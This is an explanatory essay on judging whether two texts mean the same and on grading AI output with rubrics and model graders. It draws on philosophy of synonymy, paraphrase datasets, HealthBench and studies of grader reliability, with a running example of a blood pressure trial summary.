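The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to solve the problem by also comparing structure. *Mates and the hierarchy* (Rattan and Durand, 2022) explains that Carnap required two sentences to be built in the same way from matching parts. This requirement separates the two mathematical truths. It would be too strict for checking rewrites, because an editor who splits a long sentence in two, or explains a technical term in a phrase, changes the structure on purpose.

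The blood pressure trial shows a different failure. Suppose a summary changes "Systolic pressure fell by 8 mmHg on drug A" to "Drug A cut systolic pressure by 8 mmHg". The second sentence entails the first. Strictly, the first doesn't entail the second, because pressure can fall for other reasons while people take a drug. But many readers would infer that the drug was responsible, and under the usual definition of textual entailment that may be enough. The two sentences would then pass an entailment check in both directions, even though the summary has added a causal claim.

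A more reliable check is to look for a situation in which one sentence is true and the other false. The placebo result in the trial report is an example, but a judge who sees only the two sentences may not think of a placebo, so showing the judge the source too helps.

### Doubts about sameness of meaning

Some philosophers have doubted that "means the same" marks any definite relation. W. V. Quine argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) that it is not clear when two expressions should count as alike in meaning. One possible test is whether swapping one for the other ever makes a true sentence false. If every creature with a heart also has kidneys, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" pass this test in any plain statement about animals, though they differ in meaning. The word "necessarily" would separate them, since creatures with hearts necessarily have hearts but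 do not necessarily have kidneys. Quine replied that this use of "necessarily" makes sense only to someone who already understands truth by virtue of meaning, which synonymy was supposed to explain.

Quine later extended the doubt to translation. In his example, a linguist hears speakers of an unknown language call out "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "attached part of a rabbit", and by adjusting the translations of other words, the linguist can make either choice fit everything the speakers do. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. This is mostly not a problem for an editor comparing a translated leaflet with its original, because a difference that never affects what anyone says or does will not affect patients either.

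Nelson Goodman went further and argued that no two different expressions have exactly the same meaning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains. Goodman wanted to explain meaning through the things that words apply to. "Unicorn" and "centaur" both apply to nothing, so they would mean the same. But pictures of unicorns are not pictures of centaurs, so the compounds "unicorn-picture" and "centaur-picture" apply to different things. Goodman therefore required that two terms with the same meaning apply to the same things both on their own and in all their compounds.

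No two terms can meet that condition. The phrase "is a bachelor but not an unmarried man" describes a bachelor but doesn't describe an unmarried man, so "bachelor-description" and "unmarried-man-description" apply to different phrases. The same construction works for any pair of terms. Goodman accepted this result and concluded that likeness of meaning comes in degrees. Terms that differ only in such contrived compounds are more alike in meaning than "unicorn" and "centaur".

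*A reconception of meaning* objects that this proof in effect allows quotation, which Goodman himself wanted to exclude. Two different words always differ in some way when quoted. For example, "attorney" has eight letters and "lawyer" has six. The paper still keeps the idea that likeness of meaning comes in degrees, and measures it by how far two expressions are interchangeable in the contexts that matter.

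Benson Mates found a puzzle that does not depend on odd compounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church* gives a version with "lawyer" and "attorney", assuming that they are synonyms:

1. Nobody doubts that whoever believes that lawyers are wealthy believes that lawyers are wealthy.
2. Nobody doubts that whoever believes that lawyers are wealthy believes that attorneys are wealthy.

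The first sentence is clearly true. The second seems false, because some people do doubt it, including philosophers who think a person could believe one thing and not the other. Yet the two sentences differ only by a synonym. Hilary Putnam concluded that "lawyer" and "attorney" would then not be synonyms, and neither would any other two terms.

Church answered by translating the two sentences into a language that has one word for both synonyms. There they become the same sentence, so they can't differ in truth. On his account, people who think they doubt the second sentence are really doubting a claim about English words. Rattan and Durand instead propose that synonymy has several strengths, so two words can share a meaning in plain statements and still differ inside reports of what people believe about other people's beliefs.

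Scheffler (1955), in *On Synonymy and Indirect Discourse*, found Church's approach unsatisfactory. Someone who confuses the names for eye specialists might accept that eye-doctors are eye-doctors but deny believing that eye-doctors are oculists. Scheffler thought that, in one reasonable sense of "belief", listeners should take such a person at their word. He suggested that reports of speech and belief depend on a relation he called "rephrasal", which is a matter of degree and varies with the purpose of the report. It is sometimes stricter than synonymy and sometimes much looser.

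Two terms for the same condition may not be interchangeable when a text reports what someone said, believed or agreed to. "High blood pressure" can replace "hypertension" in a description of the trial. But suppose a patient said she had never had hypertension, thinking the word meant being tense. An editor who changes her statement to "she said she had never had high blood pressure" misreports her.

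### How well people agree

H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson defended the ordinary notion of sameness of meaning against Quine by arguing that people already have a working grasp of it. Goodman denied that he had such a grasp. Paraphrase datasets give some evidence on this question, since their builders had to tell annotators what to count as the same and then measure how often the annotators agreed.

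The Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, which Bill Dolan and Chris Brockett published in 2005, has 5,801 pairs of sentences from news stories. The annotators could accept a pair as equivalent despite small differences in detail. Two annotators agreed on about 83% of the pairs, a third settled the rest, and 67% of all pairs were labelled equivalent. If each annotator accepted about 67%, they would agree on 56% by chance, so kappa is about 0.6, close to the figure for the first shared task on entailment. People therefore share a notion of sameness, but it doesn't settle every case.

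A series of shared tasks on semantic similarity replaced the yes-or-no question with a scale from 0 to 5. A score of 5 meant that two sentences were completely equivalent, 4 that they differed in unimportant details, and 3 that some important information differed or was missing. This fits Goodman's view that likeness has degrees, but annotators still had to decide which details were important, and the instructions did not specify a reader or purpose.

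Another dataset, PAWS, contains pairs of sentences that share nearly all their words, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". When it was published in 2019, models trained on earlier paraphrase data got fewer than 40% of these pairs right, and adding PAWS to their training raised this to 85%. The trial summary that swapped the drug and placebo groups makes the same kind of swap, and a model that had learned to rely on shared words would probably have missed it.

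### "Close enough" does not chain

Any tolerance for small differences creates a problem when there are more than two texts. Consider:

- A: Drug A may help some patients.
- B: Drug A can help patients.
- C: Drug A helps patients.

A lenient judge could accept A and B as equivalent, and also B and C. But A allows that the drug might help nobody, while C reads as an established general fact, so the same judge could reasonably decide that A and C differ. If three editors each make one such change in turn, every edit passes and the final text claims much more than the first. Comparing each version with the original instead of the previous version prevents this.

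Strict sameness of meaning is *transitive*, meaning that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Farquhar and colleagues rely on this when they compare a new answer with only one member of each group. With a lenient judge, transitivity can fail, and the groups then depend on the order in which the answers are compared.

| Order of arrival | Groups | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
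| A, B, C | {A, B} and {C} | 0.92 bits |
| B, A, C | {A, B, C} | 0 bits |
| C, A, B | {B, C} and {A} | 0.92 bits |

Other systems compare all the pairs and merge any answers that a chain of matches connects. *HEDGE* (2025), which looks for hallucinations in answers about images, does this after filtering out contradictions. The order of the answers no longer affects the groups, but if the judge matches A with B and B with C, then A and C always end up in the same group, even if the judge rejected that pair. Requiring every pair in a group to match would keep A and C apart, but B could then go with either one, and the judge's verdicts don't determine which.

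The same is true of numbers. With a tolerance of 1%, 100 matches 100.9 and 100.9 matches 101.8, but 100 does not match 101.8. Fixed categories avoid this. If a program rounds every number to one decimal place before comparing them, sameness is transitive. However, 6.64 and 6.66 then count as different, while 6.66 and 6.74 count as the same. Consistent groups therefore require arbitrary boundaries, like those in the Commission's table for "common" and "rare".

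### Comparing an answer with a reference

Comparing every answer with one fixed reference answer avoids the chain. Most automatic tests of question answering work this way. *xVerify* (2025) describes the usual two steps. The test extracts the final answer from a response, then applies a function that returns 1 if that answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 if it isn't. For answers in ordinary language, the function computes a score and compares it with a cutoff.

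Simple scores often reject good answers, and they can also accept bad ones. One common rule accepts a short answer if its F1 score for words shared with the reference is above 0.5. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the answer is "The capital of France is Paris". Ignoring "the", one of the answer's five words matches, so precision is 0.2, recall is 1, and the answer fails with an F1 of 0.33. But "It fell by 3 mmHg" shares four of its five words with "It fell by 8 mmHg", so it passes with an F1 of 0.8. Farquhar and colleagues used this rule only for short phrases. For full sentences, they asked GPT-4 whether the two answers meant the same in the context of the question.

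A two-way entailment test rejects correct answers that add a detail the reference lacks, which was also the main problem with the inference model that Valjakka and colleagues tested. A one-way test of whether the answer entails the reference would accept these answers, but it would also accept answers whose added details are false.

A language-model grader's prompt can include tolerances. The grader in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), for science olympiad problems, accepts equivalent algebraic expressions, different names for the same chemical compound, and numbers that match after rounding to one decimal place, such as 6.69 and 6.7. One prompt in *CompassVerifier* (2025) instead allows a 1% difference. Neither rule is stricter in every case. If the reference is 250.0, an answer of 251.5 is within 1% but doesn't match after rounding. If the reference is 0.12, an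 answer of 0.14 rounds to the same 0.1 but is 17% too high.

CompassVerifier's prompts also include the instruction that the reference is always correct. This keeps the model from judging the answer on its own instead of comparing it with the reference, but a right answer will be marked wrong if the reference is wrong.

*TinyV* (2025) defines false alarms as answers that are essentially correct but fail because of minor discrepancies or formatting. Its prompt for finding them includes the case where an answer lists the same values as the reference in a different order. Order doesn't matter if the question asks which numbers solve an equation, but a different order makes the answer wrong if the task is to sort them. No list of harmless differences can therefore be right for every question, so the person who writes the prompt has to know what the answer is for.

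An editor comparing two versions of the trial summary can first list the differences that would matter to the reader, such as the size of the fall in blood pressure, which group it occurred in, whether the drug caused it, how certain the result is, and which patients it covers. "Pressure fell by 8 mmHg on drug A" and "drug A cut pressure by 8 mmHg" are equivalent for someone who only wants to know what happened in the drug group, but not for a doctor choosing between drugs, because only the second means that the drug caused the fall.

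Researchers measure false alarms by rewording correct answers and checking whether the grader still accepts them, but the rewording can change the meaning. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), the reference answer to a question about a circuit was "The motor will run", and the grader accepted a student's "The motor will go on". An attempt to replace words with synonyms turned this into "The alarm will go off", which the grader rejected. The paper lists this among its false negatives, although it also states that the swap changed the meaning and that the grader was right to reject the answer. Someone therefore has to read the reworded answers before counting a rejection as a false alarm.

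## Writing a rubric and turning its criteria into code

An editor can turn a list of what a trial summary must contain into a scored *rubric* by adding mistakes to avoid and giving each criterion points. A person or a language model then grades the summary against each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into a score. This replaces the undefined question of whether the summary is good with several smaller ones, but the grader still has to interpret each one.

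Suppose an editor writes four criteria for patient summaries of the blood pressure trial, and two graders apply them to the original AI summary.

| Criterion | Points | Lenient grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the side effects | +5 | Met, because it calls them rare | Not met, because it never mentions dizziness |
| Compares the drug with the placebo | +3 | Not met | Not met |
| Tells people with kidney disease to ask a doctor first | +7 | Not met | Not met |
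| Overstates the drug's effect | −4 | Not met, because pressure did fall by 8 mmHg | Met, because "cut" credits the drug with the whole fall |

The usual formula is

score = (points of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points)

The positive points add up to 15, so the lenient grader gives 5/15, or 33%, and the strict grader gives −4/15, or −27%. They applied the same rubric to the same text, and their scores differ only because they read two criteria differently, and both readings are defensible.

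### HealthBench

The best-known rubric benchmark is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and the model under test writes the next reply in each. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion adds or subtracts up to 10 points. In two examples from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a reply earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one.

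HealthBench uses the formula above, so a single reply can score below zero. A model's overall score is the average over all conversations, limited to the range from 0 to 1. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades the replies, judging one criterion at a time.

To check the grader, physicians also judged whether replies met 34 criteria that HealthBench uses across many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed these 60,896 judgements in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met", of 0.709. Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would get about 0.44. On a sample of 3,000 judgements, Agnoli and colleagues found a macro-F1 of 0.707 for GPT-4.1 against physicians and 0.681 for physicians against one another.

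The model therefore agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other, but that is a low standard because physicians split on 22.5% of cases. If every case had exactly two graders, they would agree 77.5% of the time, compared with about 65% by chance, and kappa would be only about 0.36. Specific criteria, like the one about warfarin, may be easier to agree on.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how strict physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. The criterion being judged explained 15.8%, and neither factor explained the remaining 81.8% on its own. Physicians disagreed slightly more about criteria that called for a value judgement. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation was ambiguous or lacked information, but real medical uncertainty made no difference. Each of these factors explained at most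 a few per cent of the disagreement, so clearer wording would probably remove only a small part of it.

Newer graders have done better on a different test. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and compared nine grader configurations with physicians' verdicts. The graders scored between 0.795 and 0.851 on balanced F1, while two physicians compared with each other scored 0.756. The comparison favours the graders, because the researchers measured them against verdicts reached after physicians had settled their disagreements.

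Researchers still use the original HealthBench. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues sent 3,611 of its questions to Google and graded the AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the search results. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, with 54.2% on accuracy criteria and 21.6% on completeness. The completeness score may be low partly because the overviews averaged 283 words and the physicians wrote their criteria for longer chatbot replies.

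The same study shows why specific criteria are useful. When a rubric included the general criterion that the reply contain no factually incorrect information, 93.4% of overviews met it. When physicians had named a particular inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of overviews made such a claim, and that share was 28% among overviews that had passed the general check. GPT-4.1 graded both kinds of criterion, and it seems to have missed errors unless a physician had specified them.

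HealthBench has several successors. HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in 2026, uses real conversations between clinicians and chatbots. *ClinConsensus* has 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each, and gives no credit to a reply that meets fewer than 10 of them. Outside medicine, PRBench covers finance and law, ProfBench includes finance, consulting and physics, and ACE covers everyday tasks such as shopping and cooking.

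### Choosing and wording the criteria

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for generating rubrics automatically and sets out rules for individual criteria. Each criterion should be clear, test only one thing, and make sense without other criteria or outside references. The grader receives only the reply and one criterion, not the question, so the criterion has to contain any other information the grader needs.

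The trial rubric breaks these rules. A grader can't tell whether a summary "overstates the drug's effect" without knowing that the best estimate is 5 mmHg. The editor could write "Credits the drug with a fall of more than 5 mmHg, for example by stating that it cut pressure by 8 mmHg". The first criterion could become "States that about 12% of patients on the drug felt dizzy". Both graders would then give the AI summary −4 out of 15, because the editor has already decided the two points on which they differed. However, a summary stating only that dizziness was three times as common with the drug as with the placebo would now fail the first criterion, although a patient might find it more useful.

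Testing one thing at a time can also give a fault too much weight. If the editor replaced the dizziness criterion with separate 5-point criteria for the drug rate, the placebo rate and the comparison between them, dizziness would be worth 15 points and kidney disease still only 7. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, compare this to a physician who counts two blood tests for inflammation as independent evidence. Their method reduces the weight of criteria whose verdicts are correlated.

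Rubrics should be complete but short, because every criterion takes time to grade and gives the grader another chance to err. Tkachenko and colleagues measured this trade-off by ranking eight models' replies to each task with a generated rubric and with an expert-written one, then computing the rank correlation between the two. The first generated rubrics had about 21 criteria and a correlation of 0.364. Adding missing criteria raised the number to 31 and the correlation to 0.395. Removing misleading ones left about 27 criteria and raised the correlation to 0.408. A second round raised it to 0.428, so the generated rubrics still ranked replies quite differently from the experts' rubrics.

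A poor rubric can make a model's judgments less accurate than having no rubric. In a test by Shen and colleagues, GPT-4o picked the better of two replies 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% with a rubric it had written from the question alone. Letting it also see sample replies before writing the rubric raised its accuracy to 66.8%, and the researchers' full method raised it to 73.3%. On a second benchmark, even rubrics based on sample replies lowered its accuracy slightly, from 67.1% to 64.7%.

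Tkachenko and colleagues leave out basic criteria that every model would meet, because these don't help to rank replies. This suits people comparing models, but an editor checking advice about warfarin should keep the criterion against doubling the dose even if 999 replies in 1,000 pass it, because the one that fails could seriously harm someone.

### Who decides that the list is complete

Physicians write the HealthBench rubrics and decide what each one covers and how many points each item is worth. *GAPS* (2025) objects that the physicians give no reason for ranking one item above another, and introduces a rival benchmark whose criteria are generated from medical guidelines. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), fourteen Chinese clinicians divided the work of writing criteria, checking the evidence and settling disputes. They linked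 every medical criterion to at least one source and matched its wording to the strength of the evidence, distinguishing "suggestive of" from "diagnostic of".

These procedures can show whether the items on a list are justified. *Position* (2026), a paper on treatment outcomes in medical AI, reports such a check of HealthBench Professional's 1,135 criteria. The check excluded 150 that were not clinical. A language model found that medical guidelines supported 881 of the other 985 (89%), contradicted 28, did not cover 67, and reported a lack of evidence or consensus on 9. The check could not find criteria that physicians should have written but didn't.

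Hisada and colleagues found more basic faults when they adapted HealthBench for Japan. More than a third of the problems they corrected during quality control came from the original rubrics. These inherited problems included duplicates, unfinished sentences, a criterion that deducted 8 points for good first aid, and a rubric that gave 7 points for stopping a medicine and also deducted 10 for it. They attribute the contradictions to several physicians writing criteria without reconciling them.

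A list can also be right for one set of readers and wrong for another. The rubric for a conversation about chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, gave 9 points for telling the patient to call a Brazilian ambulance number. After machine translation into Japanese, none of 54 replies met this criterion. Hisada and colleagues changed the number to Japan's 119, and 48 of the same 54 replies then met it. All the changes to that rubric together raised the score of one reply by Claude Opus 5.5 from 0.51 to 0.84.

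The ranking of 18 models hardly changed between the translated and adapted rubrics. But when a criterion was reworded and the conversation stayed the same, the verdict on the same reply changed 17.7% of the time, compared with 7.3% when a grader judged the same reply again on an unchanged criterion. A stable ranking is therefore weak evidence that a rubric gives the right verdict on any particular text.

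Earlier evidence suggested that reviewers of a list rarely notice what is missing from it. Tkachenko and colleagues address this by reviewing a reply written to the rubric instead of the rubric itself. One model writes a reply that meets every criterion. A second model, which sees only the question and the reply, lists what a good answer would still need. Any relevant gap becomes a new criterion. An editor could do the same by writing a summary that meets all four trial criteria and giving it to a patient or doctor who has not seen the criteria. A patient who drives for a living might ask how soon after the first tablet the dizziness began.

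Such tests can't show that a list is complete, and a longer list isn't always better. Tkachenko and colleagues also found that physicians' example answers for HealthBench didn't score highly under its own rubrics. Either the physicians left out things that matter, or the rubrics require more than a good reply needs. Someone who knows the readers has to decide which, and the researchers recommend that experts always review generated rubrics.

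### Compiling a rubric into Python

Adding up points lets good features make up for a serious mistake. A trial summary that met all three positive criteria but overstated the drug's effect would score 11/15, or 73%. An editor might prefer to give any summary with an overstatement a score of zero, or to apply a criterion about kidney disease only if the reader has mentioned it. Such rules are easy to write in code.

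*ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) uses a language model to turn each criterion in a written rubric into a Python function that scores a text. The model reads the rubric once, and the functions then score texts without a model. For a patient with a penicillin allergy, for example, a program could reward recommending other antibiotics and penalise recommending amoxicillin without a warning.

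They tested this on three benchmarks in which one of two texts is labelled better. ArgQuality contains arguments, HelpSteer contains general chatbot replies, and each HealthBench pair contains a physician's reply and a worse one. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrote three versions of the program for each benchmark, two of which had access to extra text-processing tools. The table shows how often each method gave the better text the higher score, or picked it directly. Guessing would give 50%.

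| Method | HealthBench (255 pairs) | ArgQuality (94) | HelpSteer (300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 chooses directly, without a rubric | 64% | 90% | 79% |
| Written rubric, judged by Qwen3-30B | 52% | 76% | 62% |
| Best of the nine programs | 53% | 91% | 75% |
| Average of the nine programs | 48% | 80% | 66% |

The best program matched GPT-5.5 on arguments, but on health the programs did no better than guessing. The programs were up to about 190 times as fast as the written rubric with its judge. The "best" row overstates the programs' performance, because Dhole and colleagues picked the best programs using the same pairs on which they report the results.

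The printed code suggests why. GPT-5.5's function for cogency, which is how well an argument's premises support its conclusion, gives points for length and for words such as "because", "however" and "evidence". It searches for strings of letters, so it would take the "so" in "Some patients felt dizzy" as a sign of a conclusion. The search for "400" made the same kind of error. The method can still work on average, because people who argue carefully tend to write more and use more linking words.

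In health, the better reply is the one with the right content for a particular patient, and both replies may contain "consult your doctor". Claude's completeness function gives credit for terms such as "side effect" and "dose" even if what the reply says about them is false. The health test used only HealthBench's five general headings (accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following) and not the physicians' specific criteria, so the programs had no medical answers to compare with the reply.

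The test pairs made the task harder. A model wrote the worse replies to meet a different question's rubric, so they probably resembled sensible medical advice. The physicians' replies counted as the better ones, although physicians' example answers don't score well under HealthBench's own rubrics. The health result is therefore weak evidence against using code to check specific medical criteria, which Dhole and colleagues did not test.

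The comparison with written rubrics has a different weakness. Their judge was Qwen3-30B, a much weaker model than those that wrote the programs, so the gap between 76% and 91% on arguments could come from the judge instead of the format. A further test supports this. The still smaller Qwen3-14B was right on 64.9% of the argument pairs when it answered yes or no for each criterion, and on 90.4%, about the same as the best program, when it scored each criterion from 1 to 10. Part of the difference came from ties, which counted as wrong and fell from 17 to 1. GPT-5.5 also had an easier task than the other methods, because it could compare the two texts side by side.

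For most criteria in the trial rubric, it is safer to have a grader answer the yes-or-no questions and code combine the answers. Exact format checks can go straight into code. If the other criteria were turned into word searches, a model could easily earn points by including the right words.

### What the official answer contributes

The five headings in the ExecRubrics health test name qualities but contain no answers. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) measured how much the answers matter, using 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Six configurations of two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered every question and then graded all the answers. Increasing a model's reasoning effort changed the marks its answers received by up to 14% of full marks, but changed the marks it gave as a grader by at most 0.6%. More expensive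 graders gave nearly the same marks.

Lin then removed parts of the rubric for twelve of the questions. The measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in marks that reflects differences between answers instead of between graders. It is 1 if the graders are interchangeable.

| What graders received | Reliability | Average change in marks |
|---|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and mark levels | 0.880 | |
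| Official answer only | 0.888 | 1.6% of full marks higher |
| Neither | 0.628 | 7.4% of full marks higher |

The graders did about as well without the criteria as with the full rubric. When the official answer was also removed, they became more generous and less consistent, and on most questions they no longer clearly separated good answers from bad ones. The exceptions were a mathematics question and a civics question, which the graders could solve for themselves. Lin concludes that the graders' performance depends almost entirely on having the official answer.

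That conclusion fits questions with one settled answer. Three of the twelve questions were writing tasks for which the examiners publish no official answer, so in the second condition the graders had no guidance on them. A trial summary is similar, because an editor's model summary would be only one of many good ones. HealthBench's specific criteria are a compromise, since each gives part of the answer without specifying the rest of the reply.

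The six models' average essay marks differed by at most 4% of full marks in every condition, whether the graders had a rubric with 26 mark levels or no rubric. The essays may have been about equally good, or the graders may have been unable to judge prose. Lin could not tell which, because no human marked the essays. Reliability figures don't show which explanation is right either. Reliability was only 0.466 on the six questions with no published criteria, most of them writing tasks, because the graders gave every answer nearly the same mark. They differed by no more on each answer than they did on other questions.

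## Testing graders and training models against them

Lin's graders agreed closely on the essays, but nobody could tell whether they were right. An editor who wants to use a model as a grader can test whether it gives the same verdict on the same text twice, whether that verdict holds when the instructions are reworded, and whether its verdicts match evidence from another source.

### Repeating a verdict

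In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight models three times each on the same texts, with the same prompt and settings. The table shows how consistent each model's ratings were across the three runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.8.

| Grader | Is the summary consistent with its article? | Which of two chatbots did better? |
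|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the chatbot comparisons. Newer models may be steadier.

Turning off the randomness in the models' output makes their verdicts repeatable, but it didn't make them more accurate. Qwen3-32B's balanced accuracy on summaries was 79.2% without randomness and averaged 79.4% with it. Taking the majority verdict of three random runs raised the three models' accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points, so an editor who wants accuracy would do better to ask several times with randomness on and use the majority verdict.

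### Rewording the instructions

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, wrote four rewordings of each grading instruction they tested and gave all the versions to five models with randomness set close to zero. When the wording stayed the same, agreement across five runs had a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two judges) of 0.89. When the wording changed, agreement fell to 0.24 according to the paper's text, although the values in its results table average 0.40. Agreement among ten people using the same reworded instructions was 0.80. That figure may overstate their agreement, since Krippendorff's alpha for the same ratings was 0.63.

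The models were more consistent when the instructions asked for something concrete. Their kappa averaged 0.69 when they judged whether an answer followed from the supplied evidence, and 0.26 when they judged the general quality of a conversational reply. In some tests, rewording the instructions also changed which of two models ranked higher.

Part of the instability may come from rewordings that differ slightly in meaning. The criterion in one version is that a reply is "understandable", and in another that it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense paragraph about kidney function could meet the first criterion and fail the second. Annotators rated the equivalence of the instruction pairs at 76 out of 100, so they saw some differences too.

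The numbers used to label a rating scale can affect how closely a model's ratings match people's. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) had small models rate the coherence of summaries on a five-point scale and changed only the labels. The rank correlation between Qwen2.5-14B's ratings and human ratings was 0.47 with scores from 1 to 5, but 0.31 with scores from 2 to 6. Llama 3.1 8B did better with 3 to 7 (0.43) than with 1 to 5 (0.31), so the best range depends on the model. One cause is that models tend to give particular numbers. On the 2-to-6 scale, the Llama models tended to answer 4 and the smaller Qwen models 2. Fujinuma corrected for this by subtracting the bias towards particular scores of a smaller model from the same family, which raised Qwen2.5-14B's average correlation over four ranges from 0.39 to 0.44. Yes-or-no criteria avoid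 the problem of scale labels, but their wording can still affect the results.

### Comparing scores with an independent result

For most prose, a grader can only be checked against another grader. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology*, Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) studied tasks where a program could also check the result. They gave AI agents raw biological data and a scientific question, such as which patterns of gene activity mark the parts of a tumour most closely related to its metastases. Agents had to answer in a fixed vocabulary, so a program could compare the answer with one that scientists had reproduced from the data. Four language models also scored each agent's work against a rubric of key steps.

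The four graders agreed closely, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.93, but their average score had a correlation of only 0.24 with whether the final answer was right. That figure understates how informative the scores were, because only 5.9% of the 792 runs passed, and even an excellent score can't correlate very highly with the result when so few runs pass. The AUC-ROC, a fairer measure, was 0.79. But even among the tenth of runs with the highest rubric scores, only 34.2% had the right answer, so a high score didn't prove that the conclusion was correct. Some high scores for wrong answers were deserved, because the rubric was designed to reward partial progress.

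Essay marking shows a similar gap between consistency and accuracy. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* reports on a study in which models gave fairly similar marks when they reread an essay, but their marks agreed poorly with human marks. The models marked weak essays too high and strong ones too low, and one essay's marks differed by 40 out of 100.

### Why agreement is not correctness

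Suppose an editor has 100 summaries of the blood pressure trial. Forty are good, 30 make the placebo error of crediting the drug with the whole fall of 8 mmHg, and 30 contain other errors. Graders A and B both miss the placebo error and get everything else right. Grader C catches every error but also rejects 10 of the good summaries.

| | Correct verdicts | Agreement with A |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 70 of 100 | |
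| Grader B | 70 of 100 | 100 of 100 (kappa 1) |
| Grader C | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 (kappa 0.31) |

An editor who kept the graders that agreed most with each other would discard C, the most accurate of the three. Adding more graders like A and B would make the panel look more reliable without catching any more errors. Models trained on similar text may well share blind spots like this. To find them, the editor needs texts with known faults, such as good summaries with the placebo error deliberately added.

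### How well people agree

A grader's agreement with human marks means little unless we know how well two people agree with each other. Essay researchers usually measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises disagreements by the square of their size, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. According to *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026), values above 0.70 are generally acceptable for automated scoring and values above 0.80 are strong. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a synthesis of 65 studies, found that agreement between models and people mostly ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 across several measures.

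Figures for agreement between two trained markers are scarcer. *LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning*, a conference abstract, describes GPT-4o's kappa of 0.731 to 0.754 on school students' written evaluations of scientific evidence as near-human, so the human markers probably agreed with each other slightly more than that. GPT-4o achieved this with a prompt built around the rubric and with sample answers. Its kappa fell to −0.051, slightly worse than chance, after the researchers removed human oversight and the context in the prompts.

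Training also helps human graders agree, though not always enough. Haldar and Hockenmaier report that kappa among experts rating summaries rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts rated conversations for skill in conflict resolution and project management, and their kappa was still only 0.45 to 0.64 after several rounds of calibration.

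Three studies of professional work report figures for both people and models. In *GDPval* (2025), people from the relevant occupation compared finished work without knowing who or what had made it, and each comparison took over an hour. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) covers marks for open-ended business cases. In *MKA* (2026), graders check whether a piece of work meets specific factual criteria, such as a computed value within a set tolerance.

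| Study | What counts as agreement | Two people | Model and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | Preferring the same piece of work | 71% | 66% |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Marks within 10 points out of 100 | 46.7% | 40% |
| *MKA* | Same verdict on a criterion | 99.8% | 96.2% |

In each study, the model agreed with people slightly less often than people agreed with each other. Agreement varied much more between studies, depending mainly on how much the question left to judgment. Experts may agree almost perfectly on whether a figure is within tolerance but on fewer than half of the marks for a whole case.

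### Graders applying published rules of conduct

AI companies write rules for how their chatbots should behave, and graders check replies against them. Grading against these rules is harder than grading one summary against a rubric, because the rules have to cover requests that nobody foresaw.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three models the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules of conduct, and had them class 5,000 replies by OpenAI's models as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem with 48.1% of the replies, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5% and o3 with 35.5%. Pairs of graders agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of the replies, and Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.42. o3 and Gemini were about equally strict on average, but they disagreed on nearly a quarter of the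 replies.

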